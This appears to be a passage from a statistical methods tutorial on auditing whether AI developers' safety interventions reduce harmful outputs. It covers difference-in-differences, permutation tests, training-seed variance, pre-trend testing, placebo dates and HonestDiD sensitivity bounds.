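Two of the four estimates are at least as high as OpenAI's, so the one-sided p-value for an increase in harm is 2/4. If OpenAI's had been the highest, the p-value would have been 1/4, the smallest possible with four developers. Reaching the 5% level with one treated developer requires about 20 untreated ones. Mitra's Gemma study had a similar limit: with three searches per model, no two-sided p-value could be below 10%. An earlier version reported p-values near 3%, but Mitra withdrew them after finding that the code had left out some possible rearrangements.

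The insecure-code study, which covered seven developers, shows most clearly how much the assumptions matter. From first to second flagship, OpenAI's share of insecure programs fell by 20.5 points, while the other six developers' shares changed by an average of −1.2 points. Donald and Lang's approach gives an estimate of −19.3 points, with an interval from −27 to −12 and a p-value of about 0.001. The permutation test gives a p-value of 1/7, or 14%. The gap between the p-values comes entirely from assuming that OpenAI's changes are as regular as those of the other six. The smaller p-value also doesn't account for the fact that OpenAI was singled out after the results were known, when some developer always has the largest fall.

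Permutation tests assume that the developers are interchangeable. MacKinnon and Webb (2020) warn that a test based on the size of the estimates may be unreliable when groups differ in kind. A developer with erratic releases, for example, will often show the most extreme change whether or not it was treated. MacKinnon and Webb find that a version based on t-statistics usually does better, though it is somewhat less able to detect real effects.

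With several treated developers, an auditor can allow the amount of noise to differ between them. If the intervention does nothing and the noise is symmetric, each treated developer is as likely to do better than the comparison group as worse. The chance that six independent developers would all do better or all do worse is $2/2^6$, or 3.1%. With five it is 6.3%, so Alvarez and colleagues set the minimum for a 5% test at six developers. The White House accord has six signatories, but companies that signed the same accord are unlikely to be independent. The test also needs a large comparison group to give a stable baseline.

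### Luck in training and testing

Some of $W_j$ is random variation between training runs. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small open-weight models on harmless instructions, repeating each run five times with different random seeds. They then gave every version 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another, although the data and settings were identical. A flagship model trained from scratch may be more or less sensitive to the seed.

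Fraser and colleagues also got different results when they repeated the test on an unchanged model, because its responses involve chance. These results generally varied more for the retrained models than for the originals. More testing would reduce this noise, but not the random differences between training runs. Comparing two developers over two releases involves four separately trained models, so if those differences have a standard deviation of 3 points, they alone contribute a standard error of $3\sqrt4=6$ points.

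Whether that luck counts as an error depends on the question. It is part of the effect on users, who get the model that the developer shipped. But a developer deciding whether to use the same safety measure next year needs to know its average effect over many possible training runs, and a release reflects only one of those runs.

### Testing for earlier differences in trends

The auditor can get some evidence on parallel trends by computing the same difference-in-differences for each pair of consecutive releases before the intervention. If trends were parallel, these estimates should be near zero, and researchers often proceed with the analysis when none differs significantly from zero.

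Roth's *Pre-test with Caution* shows that passing a check for different trends before the intervention should give little reassurance. Roth calculated what such checks could have detected in 12 economics papers. Differences in trend large enough to be caught 80% of the time would often bias the main estimate by about as much as the effect the paper reported, and sometimes by more. In the worst case, with a difference that the check would miss half the time, the 95% interval would contain the true effect only 24% of the time. None of the 12 papers discussed how large a difference its data could rule out.

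Testing for earlier differences in trend is no more reliable in the AI case. Suppose that A's rate falls by 3 points more than B's with every release, for reasons unrelated to any intervention. If the standard error of each comparison is 3.4 points, a test on one earlier pair of releases would detect the difference about 14% of the time. In the other 86% of cases, the auditor would see no significant difference and might credit the next 3 points to the safety intervention.

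Passing the test can even make the bias worse. Suppose the true gap between A and B is +3 points, then 0, then −3 over three releases, and an intervention with no effect comes before the last one. Suppose also that random error in testing makes the middle gap look like +2.

| | Earlier change in the gap | Change after the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| True | −3 points | −3 points |
| Measured | −1 point | −5 points |

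Both comparisons use the unlucky "before" figure, so its error hides the earlier trend and inflates the apparent effect. Auditors who proceed only when the earlier trend looks flat will select cases like this one. In one of the cases Roth calculated, this selection more than doubled the bias.

### Sixty-six launches that never happened

With a long record, researchers can run a more revealing check by repeating the analysis on dates before the intervention. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, asked whether people stopped asking strangers questions once a chatbot could answer them. They compared monthly posts in three kinds of Reddit community with posts in 90 hobby communities, using the six months from December 2021 and the same six months a year later, just after ChatGPT's launch. They then repeated the analysis on 66 earlier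 dates, when the true effect was zero because ChatGPT didn't exist.

| Communities | Change at ChatGPT's launch | Average change at the 66 earlier dates |
|---|---|---|
| Practical advice (26) | +5% | −0.4% |
| Emotional support (29) | −2% | +11% |
| Casual curiosity (6) | −18% | −18% |

The curiosity communities had already been losing about 18% a year relative to the hobby groups for years, and all 66 placebo estimates were negative. Their fall is therefore not clear evidence of an effect of ChatGPT, despite its p-value of 0.002. The p-value correctly ruled out noise as the explanation, but it didn't test whether the trends were parallel.

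Drift can also hide an effect. The support communities had typically gained 11% on the earlier dates but barely changed at the launch, so ChatGPT might have stopped their growth. The placebo estimates for this group ranged from −17% to +27%, though, which is too wide a range to tell. Ibrahim and Zaki base their main conclusion, that any decline in posts was no larger than 3.4%, on the advice communities, the only group whose average on the earlier dates was near zero.

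The 66 dates aren't independent trials, because neighboring windows share ten of their twelve months. The researchers therefore used the average across dates to measure drift but didn't treat the spread as a standard error. Treating the dates as independent would be the same mistake as treating prompts as independent.

An auditor could run the same check on earlier releases, but few developers have more than a handful of comparable releases, and most releases include safety changes of their own, so they aren't true placebos. Even so, a large estimate at an earlier release shows how far two developers' rates of harmful outputs can diverge without the intervention under study.

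### How wrong could parallel trends be?

Instead of asking whether trends were exactly parallel, Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, ask what follows if they weren't. One of their methods, which their software *HonestDiD* implements, limits the later departure from parallel trends to some multiple of the largest earlier one. Let $\delta$ be the amount by which A's change would have differed from B's without the intervention. The auditor assumes

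$$|\delta_{\text{after}}|\le \bar M\times\max|\delta_{\text{before}}|,$$

and the effect is the estimate minus $\delta_{\text{after}}$.

In an invented example, the estimate is −8 points and the largest earlier divergence between consecutive releases was 3 points. Ignoring sampling error, the possible effects are:

| $\bar M$ | Largest later divergence | Range for the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (parallel trends) | 0 points | −8 |
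| 1 | 3 points | −11 to −5 |
| 2 | 6 points | −14 to −2 |
| 3 | 9 points | −17 to +1 |

The range reaches zero when $\bar M=8/3$, or about 2.7. The auditor can report that the intervention helped unless the later divergence was more than 2.7 times the largest one recorded earlier. Readers can judge whether a divergence that large is plausible. A multiple of 1 seems reasonable if the release was otherwise ordinary. If the developer was responding to a scandal and changed many things at once, even 3 might be too low.

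Sampling error widens the range further. With a standard error of 3.4 points, extending the range for $\bar M=1$ by 1.96 standard errors at each end gives roughly −18 to +2, so the sign is uncertain even at $\bar M=1$. The 3-point divergence is also an estimate, and a short record may not contain a large divergence. The range also widens with each release after the intervention. If the −8 had been measured two releases after it, a divergence of up to 3 points at each step could total 6, so $\bar M=1$ would give −14 to −2.

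This method suits earlier differences that look random. If A had been steadily gaining 3 points on B with each release, it would make more sense to assume that the trend continued, with a limit on how much its slope could change. Extending the trend would change the estimate from −8 to −5. Allowing the slope to change by up to 1 point either way would give a range of −6 to −4. The tutorial *HonestDiD — Interactive Lab* gives the same advice on choosing between the two methods.

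Real release data can give much wider ranges. In the insecure-code study, OpenAI's rate fell by 14 points more than Google's from the first flagship to the second, and by 0.8 points more from the second to the third. If OpenAI had introduced an intervention with its third model, setting $\bar M=1$ would bound the effect between −14.8 and +13.2 points. The 14-point difference may reflect safety work at OpenAI, in which case it overstates the natural drift. But an outsider who doesn't know what changed in that release has no good reason to assume a smaller drift.

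### What more prompts, developers and releases buy

If each developer's own noise has variance $\sigma^2$ and testing $n$ responses adds $v/n$, then with $N_1$ treated and $N_0$ untreated developers,

$$\text{Var}(\hat\tau)=\left(\sigma^2+\frac{v}{n}\right)\left(\frac1{N_1}+\frac1{N_0}\right).$$

The table applies this to the four-developer data, assuming that any extra developers would be as varied as the three untreated ones.

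| Design | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 treated, 3 untreated, 726 responses per release | 10.7 points | ±46 points |
| The same, with unlimited responses | 10.4 points | ±45 points |
| 1 treated, 20 untreated | 9.5 points | ±20 points |
| 5 treated, 20 untreated | 4.6 points | ±10 points |

Sampling error accounts for only about 6% of the variance between the untreated developers' changes, so adding prompts would barely reduce the uncertainty. More prompts would still help with rare harms, where sampling error can far exceed the other sources of variance, and with separate estimates by type of prompt.

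Additional untreated developers help mainly by showing how much harm rates normally vary, which shrinks the multiplier from 4.3 to about 2. They can't reduce the noise at the one treated developer, so the interval never gets much narrower than ±18 points. Additional treated developers do reduce that noise, because their independent fluctuations partly cancel out, but they are hard to find. A twentieth developer would probably be a small company whose models are very different from GPT, and including it could add more noise than information.

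More releases before the intervention make tests of earlier trends more powerful and can narrow the bounds. A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog notes that a difference in trends also has more time to appear in a long record. Averaging over releases helps if their random variation is independent. With four releases before and four after instead of one of each, the standard error halves. But if developers drift apart slowly, as the Reddit communities did, distant releases add little precision and may add bias. Ibrahim and Zaki found that the spread of changes between communities grew as the two periods moved further apart, and concluded that more months of data wouldn't have made their study more sensitive. Testing one unchanged model every week doesn't help much because it mostly measures the same rate again instead of adding releases.

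A staged launch can supply many more units. If a developer turns on a filter in 20 countries before another 20, the comparison has 40 units instead of four, and random variation in training largely cancels out because every country uses the same model. The result would apply only to that filter on that model. The auditor would still have to cluster by country, even if each country supplied millions of conversations.
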